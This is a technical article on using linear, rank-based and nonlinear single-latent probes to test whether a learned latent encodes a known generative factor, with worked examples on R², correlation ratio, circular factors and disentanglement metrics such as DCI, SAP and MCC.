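# Nonlinear regression probes for testing whether a single learned latent encodes a known factor

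## What the test asks and where it is used

A single-latent probe is a small regression model that predicts one known property of an input from one number inside a trained model. Researchers fit the probe after training, with the model frozen, and score its predictions on inputs not used to fit it. A high score is evidence that the number encodes the property, perhaps nonlinearly. The test comes from representation learning, the part of machine learning that studies how models turn images, sounds or measurements into shorter lists of numbers. It requires data in which the property's true value is known for each input.

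The easiest way to know the ground-truth factors is to generate the inputs with a program. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, rendered 64 by 64 pixel pictures of two to four balls, choosing each ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates at random. Each coordinate is a ground-truth factor, written z, meaning a known quantity that helped generate the data. An encoder, a standard image network called ResNet-18, turned each picture into as many numbers as there were coordinates. Each of these numbers is a latent, written c. The encoder was trained only on pictures from before and after a small push on the balls, without the coordinates, so a separate test is needed to check whether, for example, the fourth latent encodes the height of the second ball.

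The test is whether there is a function f such that z ≈ f(c) across the data, where c is one latent and z is one factor. The function can have any shape, but c is its only input. If c is the cube of a ball's height, the cube root recovers the height. If c is the height plus the horizontal position, no f can recover it, because a high ball on the left and a lower ball further right can produce the same c. A latent whose value depends on more than one factor is called entangled.

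### One latent or the whole list

A common alternative is to give the probe every latent at once, but a good score then shows only that the latents together contain the information, which is a much weaker finding. For example, a ball might have height z₁ and horizontal position z₂, independent and with the same distribution, and an encoder might have two latents, c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂. A probe on both latents recovers the height exactly, as (c₁ + c₂)/2. The best prediction from c₁ alone is c₁/2, since by symmetry each coordinate contributes half of the sum on average. The error of that prediction is (z₁ − z₂)/2, which has half the variance of the height, so a probe on c₁ can explain at most half of the variance in height, however flexible it is.

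The difference matters when a latent is used to guide actions. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife, even though the full set of latents encodes both positions. Their method rotates the latents of a frozen encoder, which loses no information. They therefore report both the R² of the best linear readout from all latents and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation between factors and latents after the best one-to-one matching. On rendered scenes from the public 3D Shapes benchmark, the rotation raised MCC to near its maximum while R² stayed level, so R² alone would have missed the change.

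### Held-out R²

The usual score for a probe's predictions ẑ is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where both sums run over test inputs and z̄ is the factor's mean. Suppose four test pictures have ball heights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and the lower sum is 0.20. If every prediction is off by 0.05, the upper sum is 0.01 and R² is 0.95. A probe that predicts 0.5 every time scores 0. If a probe gets the order backwards and predicts 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the upper sum is 0.80 and R² is −3.

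Unlike a squared correlation, R² on held-out data can be negative. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) gives its range as minus infinity to 1. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) used linear probes on world models, which are models that predict how an environment changes. Some of the probes that took 768 latents as input, with no penalty on large weights, had strongly negative R², and the remedy was to tune such a penalty on separate data. A probe with one input is much less prone to this problem, but a flexible enough curve can still produce a negative R². No function of c can predict z better than the average value of z at each value of c. The R² of that average, called the correlation ratio, is therefore the highest achievable, and it is what a flexible single-latent probe is meant to estimate.

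### Three kinds of recovery

The criterion for success depends on how closely the latents are supposed to match the factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, distinguish three standard cases and illustrate them with an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

In recovery up to permutation and scaling, each latent is a multiple of one factor, in any order, as in (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V). In recovery up to element-wise reparametrisation, each latent is an invertible function of one factor, as in (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V). In recovery up to a linear mix, the vector of latents is an invertible matrix times the vector of factors, so each latent may depend on every factor. All three definitions also allow constant offsets.

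The ball example shows how each case affects a single-latent score. In this example, the ball's height and horizontal position are independent, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Kind of recovery | Example of a latent c | R² of the best straight line from c to height | R² of the best function from c to height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | 3 × height | 1 | 1 |
| Element-wise reparametrisation | height³ | 0.84 | 1 |
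| Linear mix | height + horizontal position | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 0.84 is the squared covariance of the height and its cube, (3/40)², divided by the product of their variances, 1/12 and 9/112. Only the last column separates the two latents that encode only height from the one that does not.

### Why a fair test allows a curve

The second kind of recovery is often the most that theory can guarantee. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) explains why. Suppose a process g turns factors z into data x, so that x = g(z) plus noise. For any invertible function m, x also equals g(m⁻¹(m(z))) plus noise, so a model with latents m(z) and generating process g∘m⁻¹ fits the data exactly as well as the true one. If the latent is the cube of the height, the decoder (the part of a model that turns latents back into pictures) can take a cube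 root before it draws the ball, and every picture comes out the same.

Without further assumptions, a learned latent may mix several factors instead of encoding one on a nonlinear scale. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for independent factors, infinitely many invertible functions m mix every factor into every latent and still leave the distribution of the latents unchanged. They also trained more than 14,000 models and found no way, without ground-truth labels, to identify the ones that separated the factors well. These results are a good part of the reason for testing on data with known factors.

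Assumptions about the data shrink the set of possible m, and many of them rule out mixing without fixing the scale. One such assumption is that each factor has anchor features, which are observed measurements that depend on that factor and no other. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) assumes at least two anchors per factor and derives recovery up to permutation and element-wise transformation. The scale stays open because a measurement that depends only on height may depend on it through any curve, so height and height cubed fit equally well. Moran and Aragam allow the same freedom in their definition of a disentangled representation, which requires each latent to be an invertible function of one factor but does not otherwise restrict the function's shape.

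Stronger guarantees need something in the data that fixes the scale. In the ball experiments, a push moves a ball by a fixed amount wherever it started, and Ahuja and colleagues train the encoder so that the same push always changes the latents by the same amount. A latent that encodes height cubed fails this requirement, because moving the ball from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the latent by 0.007, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the latent by 0.217. Under some regularity conditions, only latents linearly related to the true coordinates meet the requirement. Sufficiently varied pushes guarantee only that the latents are a linear mix of the coordinates. If each push moves one coordinate of one ball, the latents match the coordinates up to permutation and scaling, and MCC on the rendered pictures was then above 0.97 for two, three and four balls.

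A linear probe suits the ball experiment, but it can understate how well a model recovers the factors when its theory guarantees only an element-wise match. Such a model can fully satisfy its theorem and still score 0.84, which a reader would take for partial recovery. Using a nonlinear f removes that penalty. It does not help when the theory guarantees a linear mix, because a single latent can then score low even if the theorem is true. The right test in that case is a readout from all the latents. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) uses one on 3DIdent, a set of images rendered from 11 known factors such as position, rotation and illumination. It regresses the true factors on the learned latents and averages R² over the dimensions.

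### Where the practice came from

In most early work on separating factors, researchers varied one latent and judged by eye what changed in the generated picture. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, instead used a numerical measure, the Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score. They start with a score matrix that has a row for each latent and a column for each factor. For a continuous factor, each entry is the R² of a straight line predicting the factor from that latent alone. They fit and score the line on the same test examples, so the entry equals the squared correlation and cannot be negative. For each factor, they subtract the second-highest entry from the highest, and they average these gaps across factors.

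For categorical factors, Kumar and colleagues fit one or more thresholds on the single latent instead of a line. This is already a nonlinear single-latent probe, and fitting a curve for continuous factors is a small extension of it. They also noted that a high SAP score does not rule out a latent that captures two factors well, and this limitation still applies.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, took the other route and gave the probe all latents at once. They rendered 200,000 images of a teapot from five factors (two viewing angles and three colour values), trained models with ten latents, and predicted each factor in two ways. One was the Lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The other was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. From each fitted probe they read off how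 important every latent was for every factor, and they computed three scores, known together as DCI:

- Disentanglement is high when a latent is important for only one factor. It equals 1 minus the entropy of the latent's importances across factors, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Completeness is high when a factor relies on only one latent. The formula is the same, applied across latents.
- Informativeness is the error in predicting the factor from all latents.

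With two factors and importances of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the scaled entropy is 0.47 and the latent's disentanglement is 0.53.

Their results were early evidence that linear probes can miss information a model encodes. With the Lasso, which is linear, InfoGAN had the lowest prediction error, 0.23 compared with 0.37 for a plain variational autoencoder (a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it). With a random forest, which can fit nonlinear relationships, InfoGAN's error fell to 0.13 and the autoencoder's to 0.09. The autoencoder held more of the information, but in a nonlinear form that the Lasso could not recover.

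However, DCI does not show whether a given latent encodes a given factor. Suppose two of ten latents are both perfect copies of the height, and the forest divides its importance evenly between them. Completeness drops to 0.70, while a single-latent probe gives each copy a score of 1. Conversely, the teapot's horizontal viewing angle runs around a full circle, and Eastwood and Williams found several latents that resembled its sine or cosine. Neither the sine nor the cosine gives the angle by itself, so each of these latents would score below 1 on a single-latent probe, even though together they determine the angle.

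Some later designs fall between these two. In *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues describe the mutual information gap. Like SAP, it compares one latent with one factor, but it uses mutual information, a measure of dependence that does not assume a straight line. They note that every such score rests on an assumption about the shape of the relation between factor and latent, and they recommend scores that allow for nonlinear relations in most situations. Other researchers probe blocks of latents. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), a model of cell data has one block of latents that should match their factors one to one and another that only has to match as a group. The paper scores the first block with MCC and the second with the test-data R² of a regression, possibly nonlinear, from the whole block. *Towards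 Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) similarly uses MCC for single latents and R² for subspaces.

Joshi and colleagues searched major machine-learning venues from 2020 to 2025 for papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that try to recover hidden factors from data. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI, and several used no standard metric. MCC in its usual form scores one latent at a time but measures only linear relations. R² in this literature usually comes from a linear probe on all latents together. So neither of the two most common metrics tests whether a single latent determines a factor through a nonlinear relation.

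## Choosing between a linear, a rank-based and a nonlinear test

A short derivation shows by how much a linear probe understates a perfect but curved encoding.

### The highest score any function can reach

Write m(c) for the average value of the factor z among all inputs whose latent equals c, which in symbols is E[z|c]. For any function f of the latent, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

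E(z − f(c))² = E(z − m(c))² + E(m(c) − f(c))².

There is no cross term, because z − m(c) averages zero at each value of c. The choice of f affects only the second part, which falls to zero when f = m. So m is the best predictor, and its error is the variance that z still has once c is known. The rest of the variance of z is Var(m(c)), so the highest possible R² is

Var(E[z|c]) / Var(z).

This is the correlation ratio, although some textbooks use that name for its square root. Cao and Bickel (2020) show in *Correlations with tailored extremal properties* that it equals the largest squared correlation between z and any function of c.

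A linear probe can use only functions of the form a + bc. The best such line, ℓ(c), has slope Cov(z, c)/Var(c), and its R² is the squared Pearson correlation ρ². Putting ℓ in place of f in the identity above and dividing by Var(z) gives

correlation ratio − ρ² = E(m(c) − ℓ(c))² / Var(z).

The gap between the two scores is the average squared distance between the curve of averages and the best-fitting line, divided by the factor's variance. It measures curvature, because it is zero only if the averages lie on a straight line.

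For example, suppose a latent c takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, with four pictures at each value. The ball heights are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 at c = 0; 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 at c = 1; and 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 at c = 2. The average heights at the three values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The squared deviations of the twelve heights from their overall mean of 0.4 add up to 0.80, and those from the three averages add up to 0.24, so the correlation ratio is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70. The best straight line predicts 0.15, 0.40 and 0.65. Its squared errors add up to 0.30, so its R² is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625. This is 0.075 lower than the correlation ratio only because the line misses the averages by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05.

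### What a straight line misses in a perfect encoding

If c = g(z) and g is invertible, each value of c comes from exactly one value of z, so m(c) = z and the correlation ratio is 1. The linear R² is the squared correlation between z and g(z), which depends on both g and the distribution of z.

If c = z³ and z is distributed symmetrically around zero, the covariance of z and c is E[z⁴], and their variances are E[z²] and E[z⁶]. For z uniform between −1 and 1, these three averages are 1/5, 1/3 and 1/7, so the linear R² is (1/5)² / (1/3 × 1/7) = 0.84, the same as for the cubed ball height between 0 and 1. For a standard Gaussian z, they are 3, 1 and 15, so the linear R² is 9/15 = 0.60. The encoding is the same in both cases, but R² is lower for the Gaussian factor because it has more extreme values, which cubing stretches the most.

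An exponential can do much more damage. Let c = exp(z), where z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. The covariance of z and c is s² exp(s²/2), and the variance of c is exp(s²)(exp(s²) − 1). The linear R² simplifies to

s² / (exp(s²) − 1).

This is 0.88 at s = 0.5, 0.58 at s = 1 and 0.07 at s = 2. At s = 2, the middle 95% of the latent's values run from about 0.02 to about 50, so a few very large values dominate the fit. A reader who saw only the 0.07 would conclude that the latent is almost unrelated to the factor, even though the logarithm of the latent is the factor.

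Trained networks can produce curved encodings. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, trained Siamese networks, which learn to place related inputs close together, and gave each network a single latent. In some experiments, the related inputs were two measurements of one particle's motion, so the network could succeed by computing the particle's energy, which stays constant along its path. In others, the related inputs were matrices with the same trace or determinant. Their plots of the latent against the known quantity were almost straight for the trace but curved for most other quantities. They warn that the literature may over-represent linear encodings because the usual methods of interpretation fail on nonlinear ones.

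### When ranks are enough

Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation between the ranks of two variables. Bickel (2022) writes it in *Measures of independence and functional dependence* as the correlation between F(c) and G(z), where F and G map each value to the share of the population at or below it. An increasing function leaves the order of the samples unchanged, so the Spearman correlation between z and z³, or between z and exp(z), is exactly 1. A decreasing function gives −1, and MCC takes the absolute value.

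If a factor varies over an interval and the map g from factor to latent is continuous and invertible, g must be monotone. It always rises or always falls, because otherwise it would take some value twice. So when a theorem guarantees a continuous element-wise reparametrisation of such factors, Spearman correlation is a complete test of it and requires no curve fitting or tuning.

Linear and rank-based tests can both fail when the factor is circular or the encoding has a jump. Hue is circular, so a dataset has to cut the colour wheel somewhere to represent hue as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a latent c encodes the hue z perfectly but cuts the wheel on the opposite side, so that c = z + 0.5 when z is below 0.5 and c = z − 0.5 otherwise. For uniform hues, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both −0.5, even though a function with one jump recovers the hue exactly. If the cut is shifted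 by about 0.21 of a turn instead, both correlations are zero.

The table collects these cases and adds the entangled latent from the ball example. All values are for unlimited data.

| Latent c | Distribution of the factor z | Linear R² | Spearman, absolute value | Best R² from any function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| z³ | Gaussian | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| exp(z) | Gaussian, s = 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
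| exp(z) | Gaussian, s = 2 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| hue, shifted half a turn | uniform on [0, 1] | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| height + horizontal position | both uniform, independent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that the columns use different scales. A Spearman correlation of 0.70 is roughly comparable to an R² of 0.50, since its square is 0.49. Spearman values should be squared before comparing them with R², and even then the match is only approximate, because Spearman correlation is calculated from ranks while R² uses the factor's values in their original units.

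Isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls, avoids the problem of scale. Cao and Bickel generalise the correlation ratio by replacing E[z|c] with the best predictor from a restricted set of functions. A larger set can never give a lower score, so the best line scores no higher than the best monotone curve (rising or falling), which scores no higher than the best function of any shape. For the half-turn hue, the best monotone curve falls, predicting 0.75 for latents below 0.5 and 0.25 for the others. Its R² is 0.75, between the line's 0.25 and the unrestricted function's 1.

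Cao and Bickel also explain why this ratio is useless for unrestricted functions if the same samples are used for fitting and scoring. When no two samples share a value of c, an unrestricted curve can pass through every point, so the ratio is always 1. For monotone curves, they prove that the ratio computed on the fitting samples converges to the true ratio.

Some rank-based scores do not assume a monotone relation. Both papers discuss a coefficient that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee introduced. It sorts the n samples by c, takes the rank rᵢ of the factor for each sample in that order, and computes

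1 − 3 Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

If c determines z, neighbouring samples usually have similar ranks and the sum is small. For 1,000 evenly spaced hues shifted by half a turn, the ranks run from 501 to 1,000 and then from 1 to 500, so the differences add up to 1,997 and the coefficient is 0.994. With unlimited data, the coefficient is 1 only if z is a function of c, and 0 only if the two are independent. Bickel shows that it detects weak dependence poorly, so a value near zero is not good evidence that a latent is unrelated to a factor. This weakness matters less when testing whether the latent nearly determines the factor.

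The maximal (Rényi) correlation is too permissive for this purpose because it allows transformations of both the latent c and the factor z. It equals 1 when c = z², even though c has lost the sign of z.

### How standard scores respond to growing curvature

In an early controlled test, Carbonneau and colleagues computed one latent from each factor, with factors between 0 and 1, using a tangent curve that they could bend from almost straight to very steep at both ends. The encoding was always monotone and perfect, so every score should have stayed at its maximum.

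Scores that depend on the accuracy of a linear fit, including SAP and the informativeness part of DCI with a Lasso probe, fell as the relationship between factor and latent became more curved. At the steepest setting, the squared correlation between the two works out to 0.32 for a uniform factor. Scores based on more expressive predictors, such as random forests, fell much less.

Scores based on mutual information also fell, although an invertible map does not change mutual information itself. They fell because the standard method bins the latent's range into equal intervals. At the steepest setting, the middle two of ten intervals contain about 97% of the samples, so most of the detail about the factor is lost before the score is computed. A method that is nonlinear in principle can therefore still mishandle a simple curve.

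Joshi and colleagues' benchmark follows the same approach and covers the metrics in current use. They sample the factors from a known distribution and calculate the latents with a formula, so no network is trained and any error comes from the metric. Most experiments use 5 factors, 1,000 samples and 5 random seeds. For metrics that need a predictor, they fit it on 80% of the samples and compute the score on the other 20%.

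One experiment varied the curvature by setting each latent to (1 − α)·s·z + α·h(z), where s is a scale, h is an invertible curve and α runs from 0 (linear) to 1 (fully nonlinear). The Spearman version of MCC and the disentanglement part of DCI stayed flat as α increased. Mutual-information scores performed poorly here too.

The two curves are flat for different reasons. When s is positive and h is increasing, the latent always rises with the factor, so the Spearman result is guaranteed. A DCI probe can fit a curved relation badly and still assign all the importance to the right latent. Carbonneau and colleagues found that even a Lasso gave accurate disentanglement scores on their monotone curves. A high DCI disentanglement score is therefore not evidence that the probe has captured the relation.

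The effect on a Pearson correlation is easy to work out for one member of this family. With s = 1, h(z) = z³ and a standard Gaussian factor, the squared correlation is

(1 + 2α)² / (1 + 4α + 10α²).

The linear R² falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.73 at α = 0.5 and 0.60 at α = 1, where the encoding is cubic. If every factor had the cubic encoding, Pearson MCC would be 0.77, the square root of 0.60. When the factors are independent and there are as many latents as factors, only Spearman MCC is reliable for curved encodings, although the paper's practical checklist describes MCC in general as reliable under those conditions.

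Their R² is harder to interpret. The regressor takes all the latents as input, but the paper calls it a linear probe when introducing the metrics, a nonlinear probe in the experiment on dropped factors, and cross-validated nonlinear regression in an appendix. The published results do not clearly show which was used. In one experiment, one of ten factors is the cube of another and has no latent of its own, and the average R² stays near 1. A good nonlinear regressor would average 1. If the factors are Gaussian, a linear one would average 0.96, scoring 0.60 on the missing factor and 1 on the other nine. Anyone citing an R² as evidence about nonlinear encoding needs to know which regressor produced it.

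The benchmark also shows that scores based on a fitted predictor need more data. Correlation-based scores settled by about 100 samples in most settings, while R² and DCI needed about 500. With only 50 samples, an 80/20 split leaves 10 for scoring, and the standard deviation of R² for curved element-wise encodings was about 0.35, compared with less than 0.01 for the correlations.

### The case for a linear probe

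Recent work still uses linear scores for single latents. For example, *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) matches individual latents to factors by Pearson correlation and uses a nonlinear regressor only for blocks of latents. This is partly habit, but there are also good arguments for linear probes.

Linear probes need less data than nonlinear ones. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for detecting social bias in language models' internal activations. At sample sizes typical of an audit, a linear probe made 69 of 72 possible detections, a support vector machine with curved boundaries made 46, and a small neural network made 53. The paper concludes that the flexible probes lost more to random variation than they gained by capturing extra structure. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise found that linear regressions needed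 fewer samples than random forests.

This argument is much weaker for a single latent. The bias probes had many inputs, which a nonlinear version could combine in many ways. A cubic curve in one latent has only two more coefficients than a line. As a rule of thumb, each extra coefficient lowers held-out R² by about (1 − R²)/n, where n is the number of fitting samples. With 1,000 samples, the cubic's two extra coefficients lower R² by at most about 0.002, far less than the 0.40 a line loses on a cubed Gaussian factor.

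Linear probes are also less likely to give misleadingly high scores. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials. The researchers used linear regression to remove information about chemical composition from the networks' representations, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe scored about −0.003, as expected if the information was gone, but boosted trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95. The trees could reconstruct the target from nonlinear traces of composition that the linear step had left behind.

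A one-variable case shows how this happens. If z is a standard Gaussian and c = z³, the best linear prediction of c from z is 3z, and subtracting it from c leaves z³ − 3z. This remainder has zero correlation with z, yet a remainder of 18 can come only from z = 3. The trees correctly detected the remaining information, but their score could not show whether the linear removal had worked. The linear probe was the right tool for that, and the paper recommends it for any test on representations from which something has been removed linearly.

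*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a high-capacity probe may learn the task instead of revealing structure already in the representation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the same objection to probes that can approximate any function. With one latent as input, the correlation ratio limits how well a probe can predict the factor, so the probe cannot invent information. It can, however, extract information from a very contrived code. Suppose a latent of 0.73 means a height of 0.7 and a horizontal position of 0.3, with one digit for each. A sufficiently jagged function recovers the position exactly, while a straight line explains about 1% of its variance. Few people would say that this latent encodes horizontal position in any useful sense.

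The remedy is to limit the probe to simple curves, which need not be lines. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes choosing probe families that can make the same set of predictions after the representation is shifted or rescaled. For a single latent c, cubic polynomials meet this condition because a cubic in 2c + 1 is also a cubic in c. Bins with fixed edges do not meet it, because doubling the latent moves samples into different bins.

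The choice of test also depends on how the rest of the model uses the latent. Most neural network layers start by computing a weighted sum of their inputs. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) points out that later layers can, in principle, easily decode linearly decodable information. Such a layer can use a latent equal to three times the height directly, but a latent equal to the height cubed needs further processing first.

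*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much more accurately a small neural network can read a concept from a language model's layer than the model's own linear output step can. According to the paper, a large gap means that the concept is present in nonlinear form. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour, is then unlikely to work.

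A low linear score is still not evidence that a factor is missing. The survey describes work on syntax in which a probe with a nonlinear kernel recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. It concludes that when a linear probe fails, the structure may still be present in a form the probe cannot recover well.

### A rule for choosing, and what to report

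The choice should follow from the claim under test:

- Use linear R² if the claim is that the latent is a scaled copy of the factor, or that a linear layer can use it directly.
- Use Spearman correlation if the claim is that the latent is a continuous, invertible function of a factor that varies over an interval. It is also the safest choice with fewer than a few hundred samples.
- Use a nonlinear single-latent probe if the factor is circular, if the encoding may have jumps or bends, or if the aim is to say how much of the factor's variance the latent explains.

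It is best to report all three scores together, because they take very little compute for one latent and the pattern is more informative than any single number. If all three are near 1, the encoding is close to linear. A low linear R² with Spearman and nonlinear scores near 1 suggests a monotone curve, as in the exponential example. If only the nonlinear score is high, the cause may be a circular factor or a contrived code, and a plot of z against c will usually show which. Three middling scores that agree once Spearman is squared, such as 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50, suggest noise or a mixture of factors, and a more flexible curve will not help.

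The linear score can also be used to check the nonlinear one. With unlimited data, the best curve does at least as well as the best line. If the nonlinear probe has a clearly lower held-out R² than the linear probe on the same test samples, it was fitted poorly, and its score should not count as evidence about the latent until the fit is fixed.

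## Setting up the regression: what to predict and how to score it

A regression between a latent and a factor can run in either direction, and the two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose a factor z is distributed symmetrically around zero, such as a ball's horizontal position relative to the picture's centre, and the latent is c = z². When c is 0.25, z is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, so its average is 0. The same holds at every other value of c. The best prediction of z from c is therefore always 0, so the correlation ratio is 0 and no probe can do better, however flexible. But a probe that predicts c from z can square z to get c exactly, so its R² is 1. The latent encodes how far the ball is from the centre but not which side it is on.

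### What each direction tests

Predicting the factor from the latent tests whether the factor can be recovered from the latent alone. Predicting the latent from the factor tests whether the factor determines the latent, or whether something else also affects it.

The squared latent fails only the readout test. For the opposite case, let z be 0 for a ball and 1 for a cube, let u be the object's horizontal position, uniform between 0 and 1, and let c = z + 0.9u. Balls have latents from 0 to 0.9 and cubes from 1 to 1.9, so a threshold at 0.95 recovers the shape, and predicting z from c gives an R² of 1. But shape contributes 0.25 to the latent's variance and position contributes 0.0675, so predicting c from z gives an R² of 0.25/0.3175 ≈ 0.79. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) separates the same two properties and points out that an encoder can copy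 every factor into every part of its representation and still allow perfect recovery of the factors.

If R² is 1 in both directions, each variable is a function of the other, so the latent is an invertible function of the factor. A claim of element-wise reparametrisation therefore needs both tests. Single-latent probes usually use the readout direction, which predicts the factor from the latent, and its scores are easier to compare across latents. Replacing the latent c with exp(c) does not change the best readout score, because the probe can take the logarithm. It usually changes an imperfect score in the other direction, because those errors are in the latent's units.

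The squared latent scores exactly 0 only because z is symmetric around 0. If z is uniform between −1 and 3, only latent values below 1 correspond to two possible values of z. Half of the pictures have an average squared error of 1/3 and the other half have none, so the overall error is 1/6. The variance of z is 4/3, and the best R² is 1 − (1/6)/(4/3) = 0.875. A latent can therefore score close to 0.9 even when it has lost the sign of the factor in half of the data. A plot of z against c shows this loss as two branches of z values over the same range of c.

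### Angles and hues

Squared error works badly for circular factors. On a scale from 0 to 2π, the angles 0.01 and 6.27 point in almost the same direction, but squared error penalizes confusing them almost as much as the worst possible mistake. Some researchers leave such factors out. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), for example, excludes periodic factors such as orientation because they are problematic to learn. A probe can predict them if it has a suitable target.

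The raw angle is a poor target. Let c = sin θ, with θ uniform between 0 and 2π. A latent of 0.5 leaves two candidates, π/6 and 5π/6, whose average is π/2. Every positive latent gives this same average, and every negative latent gives 3π/2. The best predictor is therefore a step that uses only the latent's sign. Its predictions always lie π/2 away from the overall mean of π, so their variance is π²/4. The variance of θ is (2π)²/12 = π²/3, and the best R² is

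(π²/4) / (π²/3) = 0.75.

For a straight line, the covariance of θ and sin θ is −1, because θ sin θ integrates to −2π over the circle and the density is 1/(2π). The variance of sin θ is 1/2, so the linear R² is

1 / (π²/3 × 1/2) = 6/π² = 0.61.

The latent leaves two candidate angles for almost every picture, even though a score of 0.75 could suggest a mostly successful encoding. The score also depends on where the range of angles starts. If the same angles are expressed from −π/2 to 3π/2, the two candidates average π/2 at every value of c, so the best R² is 0. A latent equal to cos θ scores 0 with the first range and 0.75 with the second.

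This can distort comparisons between latents. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a representation with two latents for each angle, its sine and its cosine. The two latents are equally informative, and the mutual information gap was 0. But SAP, which measures the gap between the two best linear scores for each factor, was 0.6, because a linear fit on the sine explains most of the variance of the raw angle while a linear fit on the cosine explains almost none.

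A better target is the pair v = (cos θ, sin θ), the point on the unit circle at angle θ. The probe still has one latent as input but now has two outputs, and the score is

R² = 1 − Σ|v − v̂|² / Σ|v − v̄|²,

where |v − v̂| is the distance between the true and predicted points. If c = sin θ, the probe predicts the sine exactly. The cosine is √(1 − c²) or −√(1 − c²) with equal probability, so its best prediction is 0. Each coordinate has variance 1/2, so R² is 0.5. Starting the range of angles elsewhere only rotates the circle, which leaves the distances and the score unchanged.

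A latent that determines the angle scores 1 on this target, often with a simpler curve than for the raw hue z. For example, when the latent c was the hue shifted by half a turn, the probe needed a function with a jump to predict z. To predict the pair, it only has to learn sin(2πz) = −sin(2πc) and cos(2πz) = −cos(2πc), which are both smooth.

Adding up the errors of both coordinates, as in the formula above, is safer than averaging two separate R² values. If all the angles are close to 0, the cosine hardly varies and its own R² is mostly noise. The target should also match the object's symmetry. A plain rectangle looks the same after half a turn, so no model can recover its full angle from a picture, and the target should be (cos 2θ, sin 2θ).

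### How CITRIS scores angles and categories

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) describe a complete procedure for mixed types of factor in *CITRIS*. Their method learns latents from image sequences in which interventions sometimes change a known factor. The factors include positions, rotation angles, hues and an object's shape, and the method may assign several latents to one factor. To test the latents, they freeze the model and train a small neural network on each set of latents to predict every factor. They fit these networks on 40% of a 25,000-image test set, in which they sampled the factors independently, and score them on the other 60%. For two comparison methods that do not assign latents to factors, they score each latent separately, so the procedure is a single-latent probe in those cases.

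For angles and hues, the network outputs a two-dimensional vector. The loss is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this vector and the true point on the unit circle. This loss ignores the vector's length, so training includes a small penalty to keep the length stable. The Spearman correlation is averaged over the sine and the cosine, because angles have no unique ranking.

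Their R² for angles replaces the difference between the true and predicted values with the cosine distance, and the ordinary mean with an angle mean calculated from the average sine and average cosine. This R² is not directly comparable with the R² of the pair. For c = sin θ, a probe trained on cosine distance predicts π/2 or 3π/2, and its distance from the true angle is 1 − |c|. The average of |c| is 2/π, and any fixed direction has an average distance of 1 from uniform angles, so the score is 2/π = 0.64. If the distances are squared, as in the usual R² formula, the score is 0.85. The paper's wording suggests squaring but is ambiguous. Both scores are higher than the pair's 0.5 because the baseline must be a point on the circle, whereas the mean of the pair is the circle's centre, which is closer to the data on average. Anyone reporting a circular R² should therefore give its formula.

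For categorical factors, Lippe and colleagues train with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a low predicted probability for the correct category. For scoring, they replace the mean with the most frequent category and the squared difference with a check of whether two categories match. The score is then

1 − (error rate of the probe) / (error rate of always guessing the most frequent category).

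If 90% of the objects are teapots, a probe that always predicts a teapot is right 90% of the time but scores 0.

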